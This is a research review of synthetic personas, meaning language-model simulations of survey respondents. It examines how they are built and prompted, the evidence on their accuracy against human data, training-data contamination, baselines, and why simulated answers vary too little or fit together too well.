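# Synthetic personas as substitutes for people in healthcare, education and policy research

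## What synthetic personas are and how they are made to answer

A synthetic persona is a description of a person given to a large language model, which answers questions or acts as that person. The description may be a single line ("a 34-year-old teacher in Leeds") or the transcript of a two-hour interview. Researchers put the same questions to hundreds or thousands of personas and treat the answers as if they came from a sample of people. The result is called a synthetic sample, or silicon sample. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), silicon samples are now used to estimate public opinion, do market research and test questionnaires, and the market research body Esomar has issued guidance for companies that buy synthetic data.

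A digital twin is a synthetic persona built from one real person's earlier answers or interview, so a researcher can check its answers against that person's own. Engineers and clinical trial researchers use the same term for other things. A simulated user holds a conversation or uses a product, whereas a survey persona only answers questions. Chatbot developers rely on simulated users so they can test a model over many turns of dialogue without recruiting people for every new version (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*).

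Synthetic personas resemble several older practices. Product designers have long written personas, fictional profiles that help a team keep a group of customers in mind. *The Use of Large Language Models in HCI* (Salminen, Amin and colleagues, 2025) treats commercial "synthetic users" as a continuation of that habit. But a design persona is a document, and nobody expects it to answer a question its writers never thought of. Medical schools hire actors to play patients so that students can practise taking a history. The actor works from a prepared case, and the school wants to learn about the student, not about patients. Hospitals and statistical agencies also release artificial records, generated from a statistical model of a real dataset, so that analysts can work without seeing anyone's file. Those records cover only variables that somebody has already collected. A synthetic persona will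 answer questions that no real person has been asked, so there are no human answers to check its answers against.

### Why a language model can answer in character

The model is first trained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Predicting how an angry commuter's forum post will continue takes some grasp of how angry commuters write and what they complain about. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the resulting model to an author who has to model characters in order to write them.

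Kang and colleagues put the idea in a formula. Let *c* be the text so far, *u* the next thing somebody says, and *z* everything unstated about the speaker: beliefs, mood, aims. Then

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

The probability that a language model gives a particular reply is an average of how likely each possible speaker would be to give it, weighted by how well that speaker fits the text so far. A persona prompt changes these weights. For example, adding "retired miner" to the text gives less weight to speakers who are not retired miners.

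In a second stage of training, developers tune the model to follow instructions and to reply as one particular character, which *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes as a helpful, honest and harmless "AI Assistant". The tuned model can still play other characters, but according to Kang and colleagues, its personality no longer adapts freely to the text it is given. They compared models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families before and after tuning. The untuned models assigned real human replies about the same probability as their own output, while the tuned models assigned human replies a much lower probability than their own. Most researchers still use tuned models because they are easier to instruct and untuned ones sometimes go off topic.

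Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete this explanation is, even for the assistant character they mainly want to explain.

### One synthetic survey, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a network of clinics in Ohio wants to know whether adults with type 2 diabetes would use video appointments for routine check-ups.

The team starts by defining the population, for example adults living in Ohio this year who have a diagnosis. The model will use its training data to fill in any details the team leaves out.

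The team then needs profiles. If a survey of real people exists, it can copy each respondent's traits, such as age, sex and schooling, into a profile, so that the synthetic sample has the same mix of traits as the survey. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study of cultural preferences, matched its personas to 9,249 survey respondents this way. Otherwise the team can draw profiles from census tables. It needs to draw combinations of traits rather than one trait at a time, or the sample will contain implausible people, such as widowed nineteen-year-olds on a pension. The team can also have a language model write the profiles. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) do this in two stages with Gemma 3 27B. The first stage places each person on the dimensions that matter for the topic, such as budget and diet for customers of a food delivery app, and the second writes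 a fuller description based on that position. They want the population to cover the whole range of possible people, including rare ones, so that they can stress-test products. A percentage from such a population means little until someone resamples the population to match a real one. Invented biographies can also skew a sample unintentionally.

The prompt comes next. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) calls this kind of prompting the dominant way of building synthetic users. For the clinics it might read:

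> You are a 58-year-old woman in a small town in Ohio. You left school at 18, work part-time in a supermarket and have type 2 diabetes. Your household income is $38,000. If your clinic offered video appointments for routine check-ups, how likely would you be to use them? Reply with one option only: very likely, somewhat likely, somewhat unlikely, very unlikely.

With this wording, the model is told to be the patient. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, instead began by telling the model to act as a political scientist predicting a response. In a longer survey, researchers must also decide whether to show the model its earlier answers. Paglieri and colleagues clear the memory after every question so that one answer cannot affect the next. Real respondents remember their earlier answers and are influenced by them, so clearing the memory removes an effect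 that is present in human surveys.

Now the model has to answer, and here there is more choice than one might expect, because a language model produces free text and a survey needs a ticked box. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for putting questionnaires to models, sorts the options roughly like this:

- Read off the probability the model assigns to the first word or word-fragment of each answer option.
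- Force the model to output a valid option, or to write down a probability for every option.
- Let it answer freely, then classify the text in a second step.

The method used to get answers from a model affects the results. Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million answers with ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families and compared them with four American and German surveys of political attitudes. On two of the German surveys, scores for matching individuals, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by more than 0.35 even among set-ups that beat a random shuffle of the human answers. Forcing the model to choose one valid option matched individuals best overall. Asking it to write a probability for each option best reproduced the spread of answers within a group. The researchers also reversed the order of the options and replaced their full text with letters, which should not affect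 the answers. Among models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement across these versions was 0.74 with a forced choice and 0.27 with first-word probabilities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The last step is to add up. With a single answer, a persona counts as 1 for the option it picked and 0 for the others. With probabilities, it contributes a fraction to each. For a group *g* of *n* personas, the estimated share choosing option *k* is the plain average:

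$$\hat{p}_g(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in g} p_i(k)$$

How the team picks answers from the model's probabilities can badly distort this average. Suppose the model gives every patient in the clinic survey a 60% chance of "somewhat likely" and a 40% chance of "somewhat unlikely". If the team always takes the most probable answer, it reports that 100% of patients are somewhat likely to use video. If it draws answers at random in those proportions, or averages the probabilities, it reports 60%. Researchers control how random each answer is with a setting called temperature, and often draw several answers per profile. *Tastes without distinction* set the temperature to 1.0 for GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and collected 60 answers for each real respondent, 554,940 in all. The extra draws give a more precise estimate of the model's answer for each profile, but the sample is still 9,249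 profiles.

### How much the model gets to know

The simplest approach gives the model no profile. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that the model's answers then lean toward the views of younger, better-educated and more liberal people. Paglieri and colleagues include a baseline in which the model gets only a name. Most studies supply demographics such as age, sex, race, education and sometimes party. Digital twins use more detail about individual people. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a dataset for building twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions each.

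Kang and colleagues think researchers forget that a few traits do not pick out a single person. Thousands of women fit the clinic prompt above. One run may produce a woman who lives with her daughter, and another may produce a woman who lives alone and distrusts doctors. Kang and colleagues don't consider this a model error, since women of both kinds exist. If the study needs one consistent person, the researcher has to add each new detail to the prompt before asking the next question, or start with a long life story.

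*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how much extra detail about a person improves a simulation. Its November 2026 version uses Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, had an AI voice interviewer talk with each for about two hours, and gave them surveys and experiments. They then built several simulations of each participant, withheld the answers being tested from the simulations, and counted how often each simulation matched the person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

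| What the prediction rests on | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short self-description by the participant | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With demographics alone (the second row), which is the level of detail most studies use, a frontier model did barely better than giving everybody the most common answer. Adding interviews and survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap to people's own consistency. It did not improve predictions of choices in economic games played for money, where the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with everything.

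Interviews are also expensive. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, roughly $63,000 in all. They recommend such data mainly where one set of simulations will serve many purposes. Shorter interviews may be enough, since accuracy on the survey questions fell only to 67.1% when a random 80% of each transcript was removed. Kutzner and colleagues also warn that a persona built from material about a named living person can raise problems under European data protection law and the EU AI Act.

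### Why researchers turn to them

Researchers use synthetic personas mostly because studying people is slow and expensive. In an industry report that Salminen and colleagues cite, 64% of teams doing user research were short of time, 46% were short of budget and 31% had trouble finding participants. Synthetic respondents don't have to be paid and, as the same paper points out, don't require approval from an ethics board. In *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users*, Lewis and Sauro describe how the consulting firm EY had the company Aaru simulate a global wealth survey of 3,600 people. The survey had taken six months and the simulation took one day, and EY reported strong agreement between them. A critic they quote, the research strategist Constantine Papas, thinks the results matched largely because the models had already been trained on the survey data. If he is right, the simulation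 didn't save six months, because the survey had to be done first.

Falling response rates are the other standard reason. The response rate for the US Current Population Survey, which supplies the country's unemployment figures, has fallen from almost 90% to a little above 60% in ten years, according to Conversable Economist's *declining survey response and government data* (2026). Rates for political polls are far lower. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* estimates that 0.5 to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. But response rates can also recover. The rate for Britain's Labour Force Survey fell from 36.2% in early 2020 to 16.7% in early 2024, then rose to 33.4% in early 2026, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Annex A*.

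Falling survey response is a weaker argument for synthetic samples than it looks. Brookings' *why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* points out that tax and payroll records can show whether somebody has a job, but only a survey can show whether somebody without one is looking. A persona cannot replace that survey answer, because it has no job search to report. Models also learn about public opinion partly from published polls, so if people stop answering polls, the personas go out of date too.

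Researchers may also turn to synthetic personas when real people are hard to find or should not be put at risk. For example, a simulated user can test a new mental-health chatbot before a person in crisis uses it. Using synthetic personas in surveys is harder to justify. Kutzner and colleagues observe that training data are thinnest for older people, people on low incomes and speakers of less common languages, who are often the people surveys struggle to reach. Salminen and colleagues advise against using synthetic users for marginalized populations at all.

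### Exploratory, substitutive and predictive use

How good the answers need to be depends on what somebody does with them. Kutzner and colleagues separate three uses.

Exploratory use means using personas to generate hypotheses or check materials. A hospital might give 200 personas a draft questionnaire about pain after surgery, notice that many of them treat "pain" and "discomfort" as the same thing, and rewrite the item before any patient sees it. If the personas are wrong, the hospital has lost an afternoon's work. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses simulated focus groups for election campaigns, which are also exploratory as long as the campaign then asks some real voters.

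In substitutive use, personas replace the human participants in a study that compares groups of people or the effects of different treatments. An education researcher might give each of two explanations of fractions to 300 simulated ten-year-olds and report which left fewer misconceptions, without testing any children. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) examines this kind of replacement in opinion research by simulating a survey of a nationally representative sample of Singaporeans. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that digital twins did a poor job of standing in for the American public.

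Predictive use forecasts how a population will respond to a policy or product before it is introduced. Kutzner and colleagues give the example of an electricity supplier that wants to know whether a cheaper tariff at certain hours would get households to charge their cars when renewable power is plentiful. The supplier needs to predict when charging starts, which a meter records, and a household's opinion of the tariff may be a poor guide to that. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) used personas to forecast the 2026 US midterm elections, which have a public result.

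The same personas and prompt can serve all of these uses, which makes the uses easy to confuse. Kutzner and colleagues complain that researchers often cite evidence from exploratory work to support forecasts. A persona that helps identify a confusing question about car charging may still be useless for predicting when a supplier's customers will plug in their cars.

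## What would make a synthetic sample a valid substitute

A researcher who replaces people with personas relies on four claims:

1. Training text records how different kinds of people answer questions.
2. A persona prompt brings out the answers of the people it describes.
3. Personas that agree with people on the questions somebody has checked will also agree on questions nobody has checked.
4. Answers that match people's answers will do the job the human data did.

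The case for substitution needs all of them.

### What the training text records

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, made the original case. People usually treat bias in a language model as a single slant. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, instead contained many slants that corresponded to different groups of people, and that the right prompt could bring out any of them. They introduced the term algorithmic fidelity for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. They proposed four criteria for it:

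- Readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can infer the persona's traits from its answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- Ideas, demographics and behaviour go together in the answers as they do in human data.

They set no pass marks, and asked for repeated support across many datasets and groups.

The first study used a survey in which Americans had written four words to describe each political party. The researchers gave GPT-3 a short first-person backstory for every respondent and asked it to describe the parties in the same way. Then 2,873 people judged 7,675 lists without knowing whether a person or GPT-3 had written them. The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They also guessed the writer's politics correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, where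 chance was 33%.

In another study, researchers gave GPT-3 eleven of a respondent's survey answers and asked it to predict a twelfth. They measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference between GPT-3's figures and the human ones was −0.026. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average, so the figures for individual pairs could be further off.

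The main objection is that much of the text about a group comes from outsiders. Kutzner and colleagues point out that a model can get an association right by drawing on stereotypes in other people's descriptions. A caricature of a miner could meet most of the criteria for algorithmic fidelity, because it reads naturally and readers will easily guess that it is a miner. Only the last criterion compares the answers with what miners themselves report, which requires data from miners. Kutzner and colleagues add that a model can pick up national totals from published polls without learning what the groups behind those totals think.

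### Whether a prompt finds the right people

People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any electorate, so Argyle and colleagues needed a way to correct for who wrote the training text. Let *V* be a vote and *B* a backstory. Then

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

A candidate's vote share is the average of their shares among people with each backstory, weighted by how common that backstory is. Researchers can correct the weights, *P(B)*, by copying backstories from a representative survey. But the model still supplies *P(V | B)*, how people with a given backstory vote.

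They tested this on three presidential elections, using respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Each backstory included up to ten facts about a respondent, such as race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. GPT-3 completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers compared the completion with the respondent's reported vote.

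| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, respondents | Same candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% |

GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so only the 2020 election was new to the model. It matched more individuals in that election than in the others, but its estimate of the overall result was also the furthest off. In a two-candidate race, a six-point error in one candidate's share is a twelve-point error in the margin.

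The match with individuals also depended heavily on the backstories, which included the respondent's party. For the 2020 election, GPT-3 picked the same candidate as 97% of strong partisans but only 53% of independents who leaned toward neither party, which is about chance. Political scientists find those independents hard to predict too. Still, the study mostly shows that GPT-3 could predict a vote from a party label. Argyle and colleagues didn't claim that it could simulate a particular person, and they limited their conclusions to American politics.

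Park and colleagues tested more directly whether a prompt brings out a particular person's answers, repeating a comparison from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). For 200 of their participants, they also collected the model's generic answers by asking it the questions with no information about the person. The demographic personas matched the generic answers 75% of the time and the real person's answers 61% of the time. When the prompt included the person's interview and survey answers, the model matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the real person's 73% of the time. So a demographic prompt leaves the model close to its default answers, and moving it toward a particular person takes a great deal of personal material.

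Three members of Park's team co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. A fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth co-founded a similar company. The team designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

Prompts can also make answers too extreme. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. In Pew's tests, Smith also found that digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

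### What counts as agreement

"The personas agree with people" can mean several things. Kutzner and colleagues separate six:

- Location: the averages and percentages match.
- Dispersion: the answers spread as widely as people's do.
- Response process: changes in wording, order and format affect the answers as they affect people's.
- Structure: answers to different questions are related to each other as they are in human data.
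- Experimental effects: a new message or price shifts the answers in the same direction as people's, and by about as much.
- Behaviour: the personas predict what the group they represent actually does.

Four of the paper's seven authors founded or work for Artificial Societies, a London company that develops synthetic audiences commercially, and the company paid for the other three authors' time. The standard they propose is stricter than the one most synthetic samples have met, so it does not obviously favour the company. The paper contains no new data.

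The clinics from the earlier example can show why one kind of agreement does not guarantee another. Suppose they ask 500 patients how often they would use video appointments, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and 100 patients choose each number. The mean is 3. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

$$\frac{(1-3)^2+(2-3)^2+(3-3)^2+(4-3)^2+(5-3)^2}{5} = 2$$

Suppose 500 personas all answer 3. Their mean matches the patients' mean of 3, but their variance is 0. A manager who looks only at the mean will conclude that patients are lukewarm about video, when a fifth of them would never use it and need another way to see a nurse.

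A synthetic sample must also match the real one in structure, meaning which kinds of people give which answers. Suppose most of the patients who chose 1 have no broadband, while the personas who chose 1 are scattered at random across the sample. The personas have the correct mean of 3 and variance of 2, but a clinic that uses them to work out who needs a phone line will pick the wrong patients.

Personas can also fail by being too consistent. Kutzner and colleagues cite a finding from surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with life in general and with one part of it. The two answers correlate at about 0.32 when the general question comes first and about 0.67 when it comes second. A persona whose answers don't change with the order may look more reliable than a person, but it is no use for testing question order.

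Park and colleagues took measurements that bear on every item in the list except response process:

| Comparison | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location: average distance from people's mean, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Dispersion: standard deviation relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Structure: average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
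| Experimental effects: median size relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Behaviour: average error in economic games, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 (same people two weeks later) |

Richer personas come closer to people on every measure except the games, but they don't fully match people on any of them. When demographic personas ran on the older GPT-4o instead of Claude Opus 5.5, they lost little of the variation seen among people, so a newer model doesn't necessarily match people better in every way.

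Matching more individuals can make the group's percentages less accurate. Suppose patients are split 60–40 on video appointments, as in the first clinic example. Always giving the more common answer matches 60% of individuals but produces a 100–0 split. Drawing answers at random in the right proportions gets the group's percentages right but matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of individuals. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that this conflict can arise in simulations of the General Social Survey.

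### From tested questions to untested ones

The best evidence that simulations stay accurate on new material comes from experiments. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to each version of the materials, then compared the simulated responses across versions to predict each effect. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, at least as good as human forecasters achieved.

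GPT-4 might have seen some of the results during training. In the team's later work, the correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted before the model's training data ended. It was lower in a second collection of 15 very large experiments.

A high correlation between predicted and actual effects shows that the simulation can rank effects, but not that it gets their size right. Suppose three leaflets raise people's willingness to get vaccinated by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a simulation predicts 5, 10 and 15. The correlation is 1. A health agency could use the simulation to choose the best leaflet, but not to decide whether any leaflet's effect would be large enough to justify printing it.

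GPT-4 predicted effects that were too large overall. The simulations built by Park's team did the same when the team ran five published experiments on both its participants and the simulations. The effects in simulations built from interviews and surveys had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects but were too large by a median factor of 4.9. The sample size a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who planned a study around an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people required. In one of the five experiments, the demographic personas produced a statistically significant effect although the participants showed no reliable one.

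Predicting which groups an intervention will help is harder still. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor's effect depends on another, as when a leaflet persuades parents but puts off everyone else.

Training on human data can help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, made predictions 36% more aligned with people's answers in studies it had not seen. Two of the four researchers also worked on the Park study, and Robb Willer co-wrote both that study and the Hewitt paper, so much of the strongest evidence comes from an overlapping group of researchers.

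A clinic or ministry can't assume that personas that match human answers on other questions will match them on its own. The survey firm Verasight's synthetic sample came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it missed by as much as 12.8 points. Researchers have little need to simulate presidential approval, because pollsters ask about it constantly. Simulation would be more useful for questions with few human answers, but the match was worst on those. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have little guidance on when a simulation supports valid conclusions about people.

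### Contamination and baselines

Part of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions may come from training-data contamination, where the model was trained on the results researchers use to test it. If newspapers have reported that 44% of voters approve of a president, a model can repeat that figure without simulating any voters.

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) shows that a match with published figures proves little. Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs and declares a commercial interest in synthetic panels, although the findings undercut the usual way of validating them. The study put multiple-answer questions from American and German surveys to up to 500 personas, each with four demographic traits. The models included GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Doudkin also asked the models, without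 personas, what percentage of the population would tick each option.

Across nine comparisons, the personas' choices differed from the published percentages by an average of 12.39 points. The model's direct estimates, made without personas, differed by an average of 6.27 points and were closer every time. When the personas instead gave a probability for each option, their average error fell to 5.34 points, but they were more accurate than the direct estimates in only four of the nine comparisons. Since a model can match a published survey this well without simulating people, a similar match by personas is not evidence that they resemble real people.

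Doudkin then calculated previously unpublished figures for three narrow demographic groups. Using the national percentages as estimates for each group gave an average error of 7.00 points, compared with 7.47 for the direct estimates and 7.65 for the personas at their best. Three groups is a small test, but the national figures were also more accurate on average across thirty more groups, with an error of 4.85 points against 6.08 for Haiku 4.5 and 5.09 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A company that had checked its personas only against national results would not have discovered that they did worse than the national figures on these groups.

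Asking a model to recall survey results doesn't rule out contamination. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement* asked three models ten times per question for the published 2022 results of the General Social Survey, and every reply was that the model could not recall them. The models' training data could still have included individual respondents' records. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models, could not rule out that their training data contained its questionnaire in other wording. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found stronger signs of contamination for two widely cited questionnaires, including the Big Five Inventory of personality, than for two less cited ones. A model trained on a questionnaire and the research about it may be able to produce a coherent personality profile that has little to do with the respondent.

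A fair test needs held-out data, meaning human answers that had no part in building the simulation. Kutzner and colleagues say these answers should not be used to construct personas, choose prompts or tune the model. The choice of prompt is easy to overlook, but a team that tries twenty prompts on the same survey and reports the best one has fitted its simulation to that survey, even if the model never trained on it.

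Personal material can also contain the answers to the survey questions. Park and colleagues checked 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates and dropped 27 survey questions, but the interviews still contained direct answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions. Those answers are legitimate information about a person, but they mean some of the accuracy comes from looking up an answer in the transcript.

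Testing a model against individuals limits how much a memorized poll can help it. A model that had memorized the 2022 General Social Survey and always gave the most common answer to each question would have matched Park's participants 56.3% of the time on the 132 questions the surveys shared. Simulations given participants' interviews and survey answers scored 72.8% on the full set of questions, so they must have used information about the individual.

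The 56.3% also shows why accuracy needs a baseline. On a question that 90% of people answer the same way, a program that gives that answer for everyone is 90% accurate. Researchers can use a stricter demographic baseline, which predicts each person's answer from how real people with the same characteristics usually answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* builds one from half of its human respondents and tests it on the other half. If there is no usable figure for a narrow group, the baseline uses the figure for a broader group or, failing that, for everyone.

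A result can seem good until it is compared with a baseline. The Big Five trait scores of Park's demographic personas had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores, but their average error was 0.65 on a five-point scale. Giving every participant the sample's average score produced the same error.

Decision trees, an older statistical method, used demographics and other survey answers to reach 72.6%, almost matching the 72.8% of the best interview-based simulations. The trees had to learn from other people's answers to the question they were predicting. A language model doesn't need those answers, which is its advantage on a new question, but nobody can check its predictions without some human answers to that question.

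Kutzner and colleagues also require a comparison with the same model without a persona, as in Doudkin's study, to test whether the profiles improve the prediction.

### From answers to behaviour

Even if a synthetic sample passes all these tests on survey answers, whether it can replace the human data depends on what the data were for. Some organisations collect data in order to hear from people. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but says "a core philosophical point of polling is that we ask real people". Deane (2026) confirms in *How Pew Research Center is* that the Center does not use AI to create or model public opinion. For a pollster that takes this view, better accuracy would not make a synthetic sample a substitute.

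Many other clients want to know what people will do, and a survey answer is a poor measure of that even when it comes from a person. Buying a heat pump or agreeing to an operation demands more of someone than ticking a box. Kutzner and colleagues cite evidence that people say they would pay more for things than they actually pay, and that their reports of their own environmental behaviour correlate only moderately with what they do. Psychologists call this the intention–behaviour gap, and it widens as the action becomes more demanding. If 70% of the clinics' patients say they would use video appointments and 30% do, a synthetic sample that reproduces the survey exactly will overestimate use by 40 percentage points.

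Personas may increase error because some overstate how closely people's actions follow their opinions. In one study that Kutzner and colleagues describe, simulated respondents who believed a piece of misinformation were almost always willing to share it, whereas belief and sharing were only moderately related among real people.

People often fail to take up a service because they have never heard of it, don't understand it or can't manage the paperwork. Models trained to answer helpfully are poor at imitating these difficulties, so Kutzner and colleagues expect them to overestimate uptake in the groups where such difficulties are most common.

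Some research questions are about what people think or feel, such as their wellbeing or their support for a law. Self-reports are the right target for these questions, so the intention–behaviour gap doesn't count against a synthetic sample.

There is little evidence on how well synthetic samples predict people's behaviour. As far as Kutzner and colleagues know, researchers have validated synthetic samples only against laboratory tasks and economic games, and how people behave in such games is only moderately related to how they behave elsewhere. Even in the games, none of Park's prompted simulations predicted people's choices more closely than the sample average did.

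Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, come closest to testing real-world conduct. They had GPT-4 choose the likely outcomes of roughly 300 field experiments, and it was right about 78% of the time. *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that GPT-4 did worse on studies about gender or outside the West. The experiments were already published, so their results may have been in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 also predicted the outcomes directly, much like Doudkin's estimates without personas, so its accuracy is only weak evidence of whether a sample of personas would behave like the participants.

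Kutzner and colleagues set different requirements for each use. For exploratory work, they ask that location, dispersion and response process fall within the human range for every relevant group, which seems strict for a hospital that only wants to catch a confusing question. To stand in for participants, a synthetic sample must also preserve structure across the groups being compared, reproduce known experimental effects and come with a calibration sample of real answers. Park and colleagues say their own results do not establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones. For forecasts, Kutzner and colleagues require the personas to predict each group's observed behaviour at least as well as a demographic baseline does. An electricity supplier, for example, would have to check its personas against meter readings before using them to set a tariff.

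## Why simulated answers vary too little and fit together too well

Variance compression means that simulated answers vary less than real people's. The 500 personas that all answered 3 in the clinic example were an extreme case.

Over-coherence means that answers to different questions agree more closely than people's do. Suppose a hospital surveys ten nurses. Three of the five with a heavy workload plan to leave, as do two of the five with a light workload. In an over-coherent sample of ten personas, all five with a heavy workload plan to leave and none of the others do. Both samples contain five heavy workloads and five planned departures, so neither question shows variance compression. But the personas make workload look like the only reason nurses leave.

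False certainty means that a result looks more precise or reliable than it is. Researchers usually report an average with a 95% confidence interval, which for a large sample is about

$$\bar{x} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *n* is how many there are. If 100 nurses rate their workload with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the interval is ±0.24. With 10,000 personas and a standard deviation of 0.6, it is ±0.01. If the personas' average is wrong by 0.4 points, adding more personas only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

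Simulated answers can fit together too well on one measure and vary too little on another. In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 826 Spanish students and answer a personality questionnaire as each of them. Six yes-or-no questions measured each trait, giving a score from 0 to 6. The simulated students' extraversion scores varied too much, with a standard deviation of 2.67 against 1.83 for real students. The highest standard deviation possible with their average score was 2.89, so most of them must have answered nearly every question as an extravert or nearly every question as an introvert. Other questions checked whether students were presenting themselves too favourably. Scores on these varied too little, with a standard deviation of 0.60 against 1.61 for real students, because almost all the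 simulated students gave flattering answers.

Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with people and with personas from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that the best method of generating personas passed 86% of checks on whether a repeat gave the same results, compared with 87% for people. Yet agreement with people's answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic samples. Getting the same result when a synthetic survey is repeated is therefore no evidence that the result is right.

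Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested ChatGPT in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). Its synthetic answers could match people's averages, but they varied too little and gave different results from human answers when the researchers estimated how one variable depends on another. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports that the researchers advised running the same analysis on human and synthetic answers side by side. *Beyond Averages* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulated shopping. Models came close to the average quantity people would buy, but none predicted the full range of quantities better than a baseline that ignored the details of the offer.

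### The Lithuanian audit

*Plausible but Not Valid*, published in August 2026, examines how answers fit together across a whole questionnaire. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about change at work, job engagement and their own performance. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees and had each model fill in the questionnaire as each person. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax M3. Each profile contained 11 facts, such as age, role and employer size, but none of the person's questionnaire answers.

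The researchers combined five comparisons with the full human sample into a score from 0 to 1:

- how often respondents chose each answer (25% of the score)
- how strongly answers to different questions correlated (25%)
- how consistently respondents answered questions on the same topic (20%)
- how far attitudes to change affected performance by way of engagement (20%)
- how demographic groups differed (10%).

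The best language model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89 rather than 1 because any 100 people differ somewhat from the full group. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that uses no language model, scored 0.82. It learns how often people choose each answer and which answers go together, then generates invented respondents with the same patterns. The researchers fitted it only to the other 163 employees.

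Like the decision trees in Park's study, the copula had an advantage over the language models because it was fitted to people's answers to the same questions. The ranking also depends on the weights. When the researchers gave more weight to group differences and the path through engagement, MiniMax M3 scored 0.80 and the copula 0.70.

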